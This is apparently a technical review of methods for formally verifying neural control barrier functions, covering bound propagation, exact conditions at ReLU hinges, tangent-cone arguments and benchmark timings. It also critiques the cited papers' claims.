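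The smaller candidate b = 0.81 − x² avoids this problem. The box from 0.88 to 0.92 straddles its boundary, and with u = −1 the lower bound on that box is about 0.10. Shrinking the invariant set by a tenth to tolerate disturbances also yields a certificate that a verifier can prove.

### Sampling the dynamics breaks the proof

Wang and colleagues allow the velocity interval to be computed either with Taylor models, which come with a guaranteed error term, or by sampling. Only the Taylor models keep the method sound, because the velocity between samples may fall outside the range of the sampled values. Verification was needed because checking the condition only at samples has the same weakness.

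The pendulum shows how the error arises. A box with θ between 1.4 and 1.8 has the same radius as the paper's initial boxes. Within it, the gravity term, 14.7 sin θ, peaks at 14.7 when the pendulum is horizontal, at θ ≈ 1.571. Sampling only the ends of the interval gives a maximum of 14.49, and adding the centre, θ = 1.6, raises it to about 14.694, which is still too low. The verifier then computes its lower bound from a range that excludes some real velocities, so it may accept a box that contains a violation.

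A Taylor model replaces sin θ with its tangent at the centre and adds the largest possible error, which is half the square of the radius, or 0.02. This gives an upper limit of about 15.07, which is safe because it is above the true maximum. For a function as simple as the sine, one can also compute the exact range by checking whether the interval contains a peak.

Wang and colleagues claim soundness only where the intervals are true over-approximations, but they do not say which option produced their results. This matters more for the pendulum than for their point robot, whose dynamics are linear. A linear function takes its extreme values at the corners of a box, so corner samples give the exact range.

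### The number of boxes

The pendulum's workspace is 2π radians by 10 radians per second. At the initial radius, 400 boxes cover it. At the minimum radius of 0.005, each box is 0.01 wide and it takes about 630,000 to cover the workspace, which a graphics processor handles easily.

The point robot has two positions and two velocities. Ignoring the obstacle, its admissible set measures 4 by 4 by 2 by 2, and covering it with boxes of width 0.01 would take about 6.4 billion of them. Storing the centre and radii of each box in four-byte numbers would take about 205 gigabytes. Each further dimension of length 2 multiplies the count by 200. The true worst case is higher if every split halves the radius, because a radius that starts at 0.2 goes from 0.00625 to 0.003125 without landing on 0.005, the radius of a box of width 0.01. At 0.003125, there are 1.6 million boxes for the pendulum and 42 billion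 for the robot.

Branch and bound is meant to avoid this worst case by refining only the boxes that fail. Where the margin is large, a coarse box passes at once. If only the boxes along a thin boundary need full refinement, halving their width doubles their number in two dimensions and multiplies it by eight in four. This requires fewer boxes than refining everywhere, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They report verification times for the pendulum but not for the four-dimensional robot, so their results do not show how much branch and bound helps in higher dimensions.

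Later methods have attacked the cost mainly by tightening the bound for each box, so that fewer boxes need splitting.

### Keeping the state in the formula

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, noticed that Wang's method discards x too early. Once the velocity and b have become intervals, the verifier can no longer use the fact that both depend on the same state.

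Their method is for ReLU networks. Over a box, the slope of each neuron is 0, 1 or undecided, so the bounds on the gradient are plain numbers. For the velocity, the method keeps two linear functions of x, one below and one above, obtained from a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error term. It leaves αb(x) as the network itself. Write d⁻ and d⁺ for the lower and upper bounds on one entry of the gradient, v⁻(x) and v⁺(x) for the bounds on the matching entry of the velocity, and [·]₊ and [·]₋ for the positive and negative parts of a number. The product of gradient and velocity is then at least

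[d⁻]₊[v⁻(x)]₊ + [d⁺]₊[v⁻(x)]₋ + [d⁻]₋[v⁺(x)]₊ + [d⁺]₋[v⁺(x)]₋.

(Hu and colleagues call a state safe when their function is zero or negative, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.) Taking a positive or negative part is a ReLU operation, so the sum over all coordinates, plus αb(x), is also a ReLU network in x. CROWN can bound it as a single function.

The system ẋ = −x with b = 1 − |x| and α(b) = b illustrates the gain. For x between 0.2 and 1, the gradient of b is −1, so ḃ = x and the margin ḃ + α(b) is x + (1 − x) = 1 everywhere. Bounding the two terms separately gives ḃ ≥ 0.2 and b ≥ 0, so the lower bound on the margin is only 0.2. The symbolic method keeps x in both terms, where it cancels, and gives the exact bound of 1. It preserves the dependence between the velocity and the value of b, but still treats the gradient as an interval of constants, so it loses the gradient's dependence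 on the state within a box.

Choosing the control is a separate difficulty. In an example with a double integrator (a mass that the controller pushes along a line), Hu and colleagues first try one control for the whole box and cannot verify the box. They then split it at zero velocity and assign opposite controls to the two halves, much as the example with ẋ = x + u required.

The method was tested only on boxes that cover the boundary of the certified set, by measuring the share of them on which the verifier could prove the condition within a fixed splitting limit. With ordinary training and α(b) = 0.5b, the share for a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with three states, was 49 per cent with Wang's verifier and 73 per cent with this method. The share rose from 36 to 40 per cent for a four-dimensional point robot and from 32 to 38 per cent for a six-dimensional planar quadrotor.

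On the Dubins car, raising α from 0.1 to 1 lowered the share for Wang's verifier from 62 to 45 per cent, while the symbolic method stayed near 70 per cent. The term αb is zero on the boundary, but a box also contains states where b is negative. Wang's verifier subtracts the full worst-case value in the box, even if the velocity is favourable at the state where it occurs.

None of these percentages amounts to a safety proof, since a single unproved box leaves a possible way out of the set. Hu and colleagues also removed the splitting limit for the Dubins car with α = 0.1, and both verifiers then proved every boundary box, for networks of three sizes. The symbolic method was faster on the small networks, but it did not always win on the largest, because plain interval arithmetic costs less per box. Looser bounds can be the better bargain if they are cheap enough. (The results also depend on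 treating the slope of ReLU as a step function, which Ren and colleagues say lacks the rigour that a proof of invariance needs.)

### Exact slope ranges for smooth networks

Tanh networks have a gradient everywhere, but their slopes take a continuum of values. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LightCROWN, which computes the exact range of each slope over an input interval. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and decreases on both sides. If the interval contains zero, the maximum slope is 1 and the minimum is at the endpoint farther from zero. Otherwise, both extremes are at the endpoints. For other smooth activations, the method also checks the few points inside the interval where the slope has a local maximum or minimum. Earlier CROWN implementations enclosed the slope between straight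 lines, which can extend beyond its true range.

The published comparison again measures the share of boundary boxes proved. The table gives the results for α = 0 after adversarial training, which searches for the worst state near each sample.

| System | State dimensions | Grid cells per dimension | CROWN | Wang and colleagues | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 600 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
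| Dubins car | 3 | 50 | 75.6% | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 92.8% |

The quadrotor result is a large improvement, and LightCROWN took 903 seconds, compared with 1,503 for plain CROWN. The quadrotor network was very small, with eight hidden neurons. On the Dubins car, with 128 hidden neurons and α = 0.5, LightCROWN proved 78 per cent of the boxes, while the other two methods each proved 53 per cent.

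The abstract claims improvements in verification success "up to 100%", but no entry in the paper's result tables reaches 100%, so the tables contain no finished proof. The number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension. Six cells per dimension make 46,656 boxes for the six-dimensional quadrotor, and the 600 cells per dimension used for the pendulum would make about 5 × 10¹⁶. Splitting a box halves it along every dimension, so each split of a quadrotor box produces 64 new ones.

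In results by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN proved 47.9 per cent of the Dubins car's boxes and plain CROWN proved 50.5. They argue that LightCROWN's exact slope ranges always give tighter bounds on the gradient, and they attribute its lower figure to bounds clustering just below the threshold, where a small increase in α pushes them over it. But bounds that were at least as tight on every box would prove every box that the looser bounds prove, whatever the threshold. Either LightCROWN's bounds are looser on some boxes or the two implementations differ in some other way.

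Bounds computed from the exact range of each slope are likely to be looser on some boxes, because an interval does not record how the slope depends on x. Suppose two neurons' slopes enter the gradient with opposite signs, giving the term σ′(x) − σ′(x + 0.1). For x between 0.5 and 1, this difference stays between 0.06 and 0.08. The exact ranges of the two slopes are 0.42 to 0.79 and 0.36 to 0.71, and subtracting them gives −0.29 to 0.43. Bounding each slope with straight lines in x can cancel most of this spread, even if each line is a slightly loose fit.

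The method finds boundary boxes by checking the sign of b at the corners of each grid cell and discarding the cell if all the signs agree. This relies on b being nearly monotonic within a cell. If the boundary bulges into a cell and leaves again through the same face, b has the same sign at every corner and that piece of the boundary goes unchecked. The cells of the coarse quadrotor grid are easily large enough to contain such a bulge. Discarding a cell only if CROWN's bounds show that b is positive throughout it or negative throughout it would fix this with little extra work.

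The program also returns "UNSAFE" when a box reaches its split limit, and the paper describes such a box as the place where the condition is violated. That label is too strong, because the condition may hold there and the bounds may be too loose to prove it. The box is still a reasonable place to look for a counterexample or add training data.

### Straight lines for the gradient as well

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound each part of the condition (the network, its gradient and the dynamics) by linear functions of the state x. Multiplying two linear functions would give a quadratic, so they replace each product with a linear lower bound known as a McCormick relaxation.

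The relaxation follows from a simple observation. If p is at least p⁻ and r is at least r⁻, then (p − p⁻)(r − r⁻) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives

pr ≥ p⁻r + r⁻p − p⁻r⁻,

which is linear in p and r. Upper limits give a second inequality of the same form, and Vertovec and colleagues take the average of the two. They apply the relaxation repeatedly to the chain-rule product for ∇b, one layer at a time, and once more to the product of gradient and velocity.

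On the right half of the earlier example, 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.8 with u = −1, the gradient is p = −2x and the velocity is r = x − 1. The inequality becomes

pr ≥ −1.6(x − 1) + 2x − 1.6 = 0.4x,

and the one from the upper limits gives 0.4x too. A straight line under b = 1 − x² on this interval is 1 − 0.8x. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.4x, whose minimum is 0.68. Separate intervals gave 0.36 for the same piece, while the linear bounds reach the true minimum without another split. They will not be exact in general, but the example shows how much of the looseness came from forgetting x.

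The verifier divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. If a simplex is inconclusive, it cuts that simplex in two across its longest edge. It also computes upper bounds on the margin. If an upper bound is negative at a state in the certified set, the true margin is negative there too, so that state is a real counterexample. A failed run can therefore end with a refutation, which Wang's verifier and LightCROWN cannot provide.

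Vertovec and colleagues certified the whole state space in all six benchmarks, using tanh networks and a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. They compared their running times with those of dReal, an SMT solver that handles the nonlinear formulas directly. The times per region below are calculated from the published totals.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Total time | Time per region | dReal |
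|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 1.2 ms | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1.6 ms | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | 1.0 ms | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | 15.8 ms | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | 1.3 ms | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | 0.7 ms | not applicable |

The linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases where dReal finished. The certificates are also complete, unlike the partial shares in the LightCROWN tables, although the benchmarks differ and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues mention the McCormick approach only to say that it adds parameters and engineering choices.

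The slowest benchmark used one of the smaller networks. The largest network took roughly 10 to 22 times as long per region as the others, but it needed only 9,142 regions, while the slowest run needed three million. The number of regions a problem requires can therefore matter more than the size of the network. Vertovec and colleagues found that refinement concentrates where b or the margin is close to zero. This fits the small example, and it means that a certificate with little slack near its boundary takes a long time to prove even when the bounds are fast to compute.

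*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a general tool that bounds any function written as a graph of elementary operations. Given a domain and the inequality to prove, the tool computes certified linear bounds and splits the domain on a graphics processor. This removes much of the need to derive special formulas for each kind of certificate. To split the domain into fewer pieces, Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a method that can cut along any hyperplane, whereas earlier methods choose one input dimension and cut across it. For a ReLU network, a well-placed cut puts more neurons entirely on one side of their bend, where they are linear and need no approximation.

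## Exact safety conditions at the kinks of ReLU networks

When a bound-propagation check fails on a box, the certificate may be invalid or the bound may be too loose. A verifier for ReLU networks can avoid this ambiguity by checking each linear region exactly. The difficulty is at the kinks between regions, where the barrier theorem for smooth functions does not apply.

### Flat pieces and hinges

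Fix a pattern S that lists which neurons are active. An active neuron passes its input through unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so under this pattern the whole network is affine:

b(x) = w_S·x + β_S.

A state fits the pattern if every active neuron's input is at least zero and every inactive neuron's input is at most zero. Under a fixed pattern, these inputs are also affine in x, so the states that fit form a polyhedron, called the activation region of S. A hinge is a set where activation regions meet. At least one neuron's input is zero on a hinge, and the slope of b may change across it.

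Zhang and colleagues use a network with four hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), whose sum the output layer subtracts from 1. This gives

b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The certified set is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance 1 from the origin. Each quadrant is an activation region with one of the four gradients (±1, ±1). The other twelve activation patterns hold only on half-axes or at the origin. The hinges are the two axes, which cross the diamond's boundary at its corners.

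### A diamond that passes the smooth test

Let the system be

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no input limits and with the disc of radius 3 as the admissible set. The control acts only on x₁, so L_g b is the first entry of the gradient, which is 1 or −1 in every quadrant. The boundary check for smooth functions, which looks for a boundary state with L_g b = 0 and L_f b < 0, therefore finds nothing, and the diamond passes.

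However, the diamond is not invariant. Inside it, |x₁| is at most 1, so ẋ₂ is positive whenever x₂ > 0.2, whatever the control, and x₂ keeps growing until the state leaves. Starting from x₂ = 0.3, the state leaves within 0.42 units of time. States with x₂ < −0.2 leave through the lower half in the same way. Together, the two groups fill 64 per cent of the diamond.

The test misses this because the two sides of the top corner require different controls. At (0.1, 0.9) the gradient is (−1, −1) and ḃ = −u − 4.5, so safety requires u ≤ −4.5. At (−0.1, 0.9) the gradient is (1, −1) and ḃ = u − 4.7, so safety requires u ≥ 4.7. Both controls are available when the input is unlimited, but each pushes the state towards the line x₁ = 0. At the corner (0, 1), which lies on that line, the velocity is (u, 5), which points out of the diamond for every u.

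This can't happen with a smooth set. The boundary of a smooth set is horizontal at its highest point, so L_g b is zero there and the test includes a state where the control has no effect. For the unit disc, with b = 1 − x₁² − x₂², L_f b is −10 at (0, 1), so the set fails the test. On the diamond, the slope of the boundary jumps from 1 to −1 at the top corner without passing through zero.

### Which directions stay in the set

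The remedy is to work with directions instead of gradients. The tangent cone to a closed set D at a state x contains the direction v if

lim inf of dist(x + τv, D)/τ = 0 as τ falls to 0.

In words, short steps along v can end at a distance from D that is much smaller than the step length. Where the boundary is smooth and the gradient is nonzero, the cone is a half-space. At the top corner of the diamond, it is the wedge v₂ ≤ −|v₁|.

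The generalised Nagumo theorem states that a closed set is invariant under a Lipschitz closed-loop system exactly when the velocity at every boundary state lies in the tangent cone. At (0, 1), the velocity (u, 5) lies outside the tangent cone for every input u. At the right-hand corner (1, 0), the velocity is (1 + u, −1) and the cone is v₁ ≤ −|v₂|, so any u ≤ −2 is safe, which shows that a hinge on the boundary does not by itself rule out a safe input.

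Zhang and colleagues derived the tangent cone for any ReLU network. Near a boundary state, the certified set is a union of finitely many polyhedra, one from each adjoining region, and the set's tangent cone at that state is the union of the polyhedra's tangent cones. Each polyhedron's cone depends only on its linear inequalities that hold with equality there.

### An adjoining region the control can steer into

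The result is their Lemma 2. Let v = f(x) + g(x)μ(x) be the velocity under a controller μ, and let aⱼ be the gradient of neuron j's input within region S. The certified set is invariant under μ if and only if every boundary state x has an adjoining region S with

- aⱼ·v ≥ 0 for each neuron j that has zero input at x and is active in S,
- aⱼ·v ≤ 0 for each neuron j that has zero input at x and is inactive in S,
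- w_S·v ≥ 0.

The inequalities on the neurons mean the velocity points into S or along its edge. The inequality on w_S means b does not fall as the state moves in that direction. Inside a region, no neuron has zero input, so only the ordinary gradient condition remains.

Under Proposition 1, which does not assume a fixed controller, b is valid if and only if two conditions hold. First, at every state with b(x) = 0, some permitted control u and some adjoining region S satisfy the three inequalities with v = f(x) + g(x)u. At a hinge, this means that a permitted control can steer into some adjoining region without lowering b. Second, no region contains a state that has b ≥ 0 but lies outside the admissible set.

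At the top of the diamond, entering the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, and keeping b from falling there requires u ≤ −5. The corresponding conditions for the left-hand region are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No u satisfies both conditions for either region, so (0, 1) is a counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on the same system and report that it passed verification. Four activation regions meet on its boundary at (−0.19, 2.91), with L_g b equal to −0.0455, −0.053, −0.025 and −0.033. All four values are negative, so one large negative control satisfies the condition in every region. But the printed point cannot belong to an invariant set inside the disc. Every state in the disc has |x₁| ≤ 3, so at x₂ = 2.91 the speed ẋ₂ is at least 11.5 for any control, and the state leaves the disc almost immediately. Either the coordinates contain a misprint or the network should have failed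 verification.

### From "no control exists" to a search for numbers

To refute the condition at a state, a verifier has to show that all of the infinitely many permitted controls fail. Farkas's lemma, a theorem of the alternative, lets the verifier show this with finite evidence.

At a fixed state, all the requirements on u are linear: the barrier inequality, the inequalities for entering a region, and the input limits Au ≤ c. Stack them as Mu ≤ d. The lemma says that no u satisfies the stack exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with

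yᵀM = 0 and yᵀd < 0.

Weighting the inequalities by these multipliers and adding them cancels u and leaves 0 ≤ (a negative number). In the right-hand region at the top of the diamond, the requirements are −u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −5, and their sum is 0 ≤ −5. Input limits enter the same way. If the barrier condition is u ≤ −20 and the pendulum's motor limit is −u ≤ 12, the sum is 0 ≤ −8.

Inside an activation region, a counterexample to invariance is therefore a state x and a vector y ≥ 0 that satisfy

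b(x) = 0, yᵀ[−w_Sᵀg(x); A] = 0 and yᵀ[w_Sᵀf(x); c] < 0,

where the semicolon stacks rows. At a hinge every adjoining region has to fail, so the search needs one vector of multipliers for each. "For every state there is a control" has become a search over states and multipliers together, which an optimiser can attempt.

(With box-shaped input limits, the corner formula for the best control gives the same answer inside a region without any multipliers. At a hinge several inequalities restrict the same u, and that formula no longer suffices.)

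The difficulty of the search depends on the dynamics. If g is a constant matrix G and there are no input limits, a region with w_SᵀG ≠ 0 needs no further check of invariance in its interior. If f is also linear, the remaining regions need only a linear program. At hinges, the problem contains products of multipliers and states even when the dynamics are linear. For general f and g, the program is not convex, and a solver that stops at a local minimum may miss a counterexample and accept an invalid certificate.

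The matrices that Zhang and colleagues print for hinges omit the rows for the input limits, although the stated dimensions and the proof include them. Code that copied these matrices would treat the control input as unlimited.

### Three objections

Ren and colleagues argue in a March 2026 AAAI paper that this method examines too many combinations of regions. If n regions share a state, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, or 1,023 for ten regions. The criticism is fair to the published algorithm, which searches over subsets of the boundary regions, but less so to the condition itself, because many subsets have the same intersection. Where two hinges cross in a plane, four regions meet and have 15 combinations, but only nine distinct pieces need checking: the four regions, four half-lines and the crossing point.

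Ren and colleagues also object to the strict inequalities that Zhang and colleagues use to define the interior of a region, which they treat separately from its hinges. Standard optimisers do not accept strict inequalities, and replacing them with non-strict ones adds the hinges back. Ren and colleagues say that the condition is then only sufficient, so a failed test does not prove that the barrier function is invalid. That claim seems too strong for most regions. If w_S·f(x) ≥ 0 holds along the part of the boundary inside a region, it also holds at the ends of that part, because f is continuous. The relaxation does add an unnecessary test for a region that touches the boundary only at a corner.

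Other verifiers apply the smooth theorem to ReLU networks and define the slope of ReLU at zero as 0 or 1, like a step function. Ren and colleagues point out that the theorem requires b to be continuously differentiable, and choosing a value for the slope does not make it so.

The diamond example shows that the result of the check can depend on the network's weights even when b stays the same. In the four-neuron network, a ReLU slope of either 0 or 1 at the kink gives the gradient (0, −1) at the top corner, and the check correctly fails. But |x₁| also equals 2 ReLU(x₁) − x₁, and on a bounded domain a network can compute x₁ as ReLU(x₁ + 10) − 10, so a second network can represent exactly the same b. In that network, a slope of 0 gives the gradient (1, −1) at the corner and a slope of 1 gives (−1, −1), and in both cases a large enough control wrongly passes the check.

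A verifier that works box by box can make the same mistake. On the box with x₁ from 0 to 0.1 and x₂ from 0.9 to 1, every ReLU slope is fixed, and u = −6 gives ḃ ≥ 0.9 by interval arithmetic. On the mirror-image box, u = 6 gives ḃ ≥ 0.8. Both boxes pass, although a corner they share is a counterexample. This case is realistic because repeatedly halving a workspace that is symmetric about zero puts a box face exactly on x₁ = 0. To avoid the mistake, the verifier needs one control that works on both sides of a ReLU hinge. Neighbouring boxes can use different controls if the network is smooth, because the gradient on their shared face is the same from both sides and any blend of the two controls is also adequate there.

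### One test for each region

Ren and colleagues replace the combinations with a single test per region. They call a linear region valid if the surface w_i·x + β_i = 0 passes through its interior or contains one of its facets (faces of one dimension less than the region). A region that meets the boundary only at a corner is not valid and needs no test. Their theorem is that, for a closed system ẋ = f(x) with f locally Lipschitz, the certified set is invariant if and only if

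w_i·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in every valid region i.

The condition w_i·f(x) ≥ 0 is necessary for safety because f is continuous. If w_i·f(x) < 0 at some boundary state of a valid region, possibly on a hinge, then w_i·f is also negative at nearby boundary states in the same region where the boundary is flat. A trajectory starting at one of these states leaves the set.

For the other direction, suppose the velocity v at a hinge state x satisfies w_i·v ≥ 0 for every valid region that meets at x. Then a short step along v ends in the set. If it ended outside, a straight line from a nearby interior state to the end of the step would cross the boundary outwards through some valid region. That region's affine function is zero at the crossing and decreases along the line, so it would be negative at the end of the step, contradicting w_i·v ≥ 0. Hence v lies in the tangent cone, and Nagumo's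 theorem applies.

The published proof uses the Clarke tangent cone, which is smaller because it contains only the directions that are also tangent to the set at every nearby state. The two cones agree at the corners of the diamond but differ at a notch. For example, for the set x₂ ≤ |x₁|, with b = |x₁| − x₂, the ordinary cone at the origin is v₂ ≤ |v₁| and the Clarke cone is v₂ ≤ −|v₁|. The velocity (1, 0) belongs only to the ordinary cone. It is safe at the notch, but on the edge just to the left it points out of the set. A continuous velocity field that is safe at all boundary states must therefore lie in the Clarke cone. This cone is an intersection of half-spaces, so the condition splits into one test per region.

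The theorem assumes that b is zero exactly on the boundary of the certified set and positive exactly in its interior, and that the set is the closure of that non-empty interior. Without this regularity assumption, the test can accept a set that the state can leave. For example, the certified set of the network b = −|x₁| − |x₂| is the single point (0, 0). No region is valid there, so there is nothing to check, and the test passes even if the state immediately leaves the point.

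The assumption requires a nonempty interior. Beyond that, it fails only if b has a local maximum or minimum equal to zero. A piecewise linear network takes finitely many values at its local extrema, so nearly every output bias avoids this. The particular network still needs to be checked, as with the gradient premise for tanh networks.

The algorithm that lists the valid regions requires a connected boundary. It bisects a line between a state with b > 0 and one with b < 0 until it finds a valid region, then moves to neighbours across the facets that the boundary meets. A certified set that surrounds an obstacle has an outer and an inner boundary. A search that starts on one never reaches the other, so the user would need to start a search on each.

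### Verification and falsification in practice

For each valid region, Ren and colleagues first run a local optimiser to search for a boundary state with w_i·f(x) < 0. Any such state refutes the certificate, even if it is not the worst violation. If the optimiser finds none, they use the SMT solver dReal to try to prove that none exists. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves this, but dReal's other possible result means only that a solution exists within a small numerical tolerance, which leaves the question open. For linear systems, a linear program determines whether each region contains such a state.

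They tested 24 trained networks on four systems without controls and ran the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same networks.

| System | State dimensions | Verified | Refuted | Longest run | Verified by Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 774 s | 5 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 19,686 s | 0 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 22,571 s | 0 |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 31,113 s | 0 |

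The new method reached a verdict on all 24. The older one verified five, on the assumption that its solver had found global optima. It was inconclusive on 13 and ran out of memory on six. It was also slower wherever it finished, except on one Arch3 network, where it took 198 seconds compared with the new method's 205 but was inconclusive.

Listing regions took nearly all the time in the longest runs. The slowest Decay network has two layers of 12 neurons and 7,728 valid regions. Listing them took 31,100 seconds, and the optimiser then took 13 seconds to refute the certificate. Testing each region as soon as it is found would often refute a bad certificate much earlier.

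The six-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks because Decay is an easy system to verify. Its velocity is always a positive multiple of −x, so the state moves straight towards the origin. On the boundary within region i, w_i·x = −β_i, so w_i·f(x) is a positive multiple of β_i. Whether the safety condition holds therefore depends only on the sign of β_i in each region, although dReal took 725 seconds to check it for the network with 20 neurons.

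It is hard to accept Ren and colleagues' claim that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first method able to falsify such certificates. Zhang and colleagues had already rejected two partly trained networks whose certified sets overlapped the unsafe region. The verification algorithm in *SEEV* (2024) returns counterexamples sorted by type, with separate checks for containment, single regions and hinges. In the Farkas formulation, a state with suitable multipliers for every adjoining region refutes the certificate even if the solver has not reached the global minimum. Ren and colleagues contribute a simpler test that can both prove and refute certificates.

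### When the control is still to be chosen

Their theorem covers a closed system ẋ = f(x), so it applies directly once an engineer fixes a Lipschitz controller. But a failed check may then be due to the controller rather than the barrier function. Zhang and colleagues describe a barrier network for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. The network failed verification with dReal under the nominal controller. At the state dReal returned, that controller gave ḃ = −1.30, but u = 0 would have given ḃ = 0.0095, so the counterexample ruled out the controller but not the barrier function.

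If the control is still free, testing each region separately is not enough. Every region of the diamond passes separately, with a different control on each side of the corner. In a closed system, the regions that meet at a hinge share a single velocity, and this is why separate tests suffice there. The corresponding condition for a free control is that, at each boundary state, a single permitted u satisfies

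w_i·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0 for all valid regions i that meet there.

Every Lipschitz controller that keeps the set invariant must satisfy this condition, because the theorem applies to its closed loop. The condition is also sufficient if the certified set is compact, the permitted controls form a convex set, and the inequalities can be made strict. Then a control that satisfies the strict inequalities at one state also satisfies them at all nearby boundary states, and smoothly blending such controls gives a Lipschitz controller. Zhang and colleagues mention a nearly identical condition, with one control for all adjoining regions, but only as a shortcut that can let the verifier skip the full hinge check.

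This reintroduces some of the combinations, but not exponentially many. For each region, the adequate controls form a convex set in m dimensions, where m is the number of inputs. By Helly's theorem, finitely many such sets have a common point if every m + 1 of them do. With one input, such as a single motor, it is therefore enough to check pairs of valid regions that share a boundary state, so ten regions meeting at a state require 45 checks. With no inputs, each region is checked on its own, which is the test of Ren and colleagues.

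The requirement of a common control is stricter than Proposition 1, which lets the controller choose any adjoining region. The difference matters at a notch. Picture a boat that a current carries towards the tip of a wedge-shaped pier, with

ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = 0.5 and |u| ≤ 1,

where the water is the set x₂ ≤ |x₁|. On the right-hand edge safety needs u ≥ 0.5, and on the left-hand edge it needs u ≤ −0.5. At the tip either choice is safe, so Proposition 1 accepts the notch. But no single control suits both edges, and any safe controller must jump between them. Such a controller works if it picks a side and stays with it. One that keeps changing its mind because of noisy position measurements can steer the boat into the tip.

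Notches like this arise whenever a designer merges safe sets. In *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) compute several piecewise affine barrier functions and take their maximum, which certifies the union of their sets. They first fix one feedback law and build all the sets for a piecewise affine model of that closed loop, so the union is invariant for the model, even at the notches. The boat's water is also a union of two invariant sets, x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁, but the boat must steer right to stay in the first and left to stay in the second.

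## Checking only the pieces of the network that meet the boundary

A ReLU network with 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible activation patterns, far too many to test one by one. But a boundary check concerns only states where b(x) = 0, and that surface passes through the regions for relatively few of these patterns. In one such network, Zhang and colleagues found 6,545 regions that meet the boundary. A verifier must list every such region, which usually takes longer than testing them.

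### From a grid to a list of regions

Their 2023 algorithm cuts the state space into boxes and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on b over each box. If both bounds have the same sign, the boundary does not pass through the box, and the algorithm discards that box.

In each remaining box, interval arithmetic bounds the input of every neuron. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the neuron is either active or inactive throughout the box. If the interval contains zero, the neuron is undecided and the algorithm tries both settings, so k undecided neurons give 2ᵏ candidate patterns. Many of these match no state. Once a pattern is fixed, everything in the network is affine, so a linear program can determine whether some state fits the pattern and has b = 0. The algorithm keeps the patterns for which such a state exists.

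The diamond b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| from the previous section shows these steps:

- On the box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 0.2, b is at least 0.6, so the algorithm drops the box.
- On the box where both run from 0.4 to 0.6, b changes sign and every neuron is decided, which leaves one pattern.
- On the box around the top corner, with x₁ from −0.1 to 0.1 and x₂ from 0.9 to 1.1, the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) are undecided. All four candidates pass, because the corner (0, 1) fits each of them. Two are the upper quadrants, and the other two hold only where x₁ = 0.

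The algorithm then finds the hinges, which are groups of surviving regions that share a boundary state. For each region and each hinge, it solves a nonlinear program to search for a counterexample to invariance.

Another program checks whether the certified set lies inside the admissible set, h(x) ≥ 0, by minimising h over the part of the boundary in each region. A negative minimum means that some boundary state is outside the admissible set. (The paper's appendix reverses this conclusion.) This check can miss an obstacle that lies wholly inside the certified set, because the boundary never touches it. For a connected forbidden set, Ren and colleagues rule out this case by also requiring one forbidden state with b < 0. One sample is enough because b cannot change sign within the forbidden set if the boundary does not touch it.

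### Where the time goes

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four systems. Darboux is a polynomial system with two states and no control. The others are the aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, a spacecraft approaching a target, and a linear system with eight states called hi-ord₈. The table gives some of the results.

| System | State dimensions | Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions on the boundary | Listing | Testing |
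|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.39 s | 0.04 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 619 s | 0.75 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 170 s | 16 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 s | 18 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32 | 207,405 | 12,108 s | 1,798 s |

The total was 620 seconds for the largest Darboux network, 11,749 seconds for the two-layer aircraft network and 13,906 seconds for the spacecraft.

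Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with two SMT solvers, dReal and Z3, which were given whole networks. On the smallest Darboux network, dReal was slightly faster than the new algorithm, at 0.36 seconds against 0.43. dReal took 1.27 seconds with 32 neurons and failed to finish within three hours with 64. Z3 finished only one network, which had two layers of ten neurons. Neither solver finished any aircraft network within six hours. *SEEV* explains that neither could run directly on the spacecraft because the solvers need an explicit formula for the controlled system, and the spacecraft's controller has no simple one.

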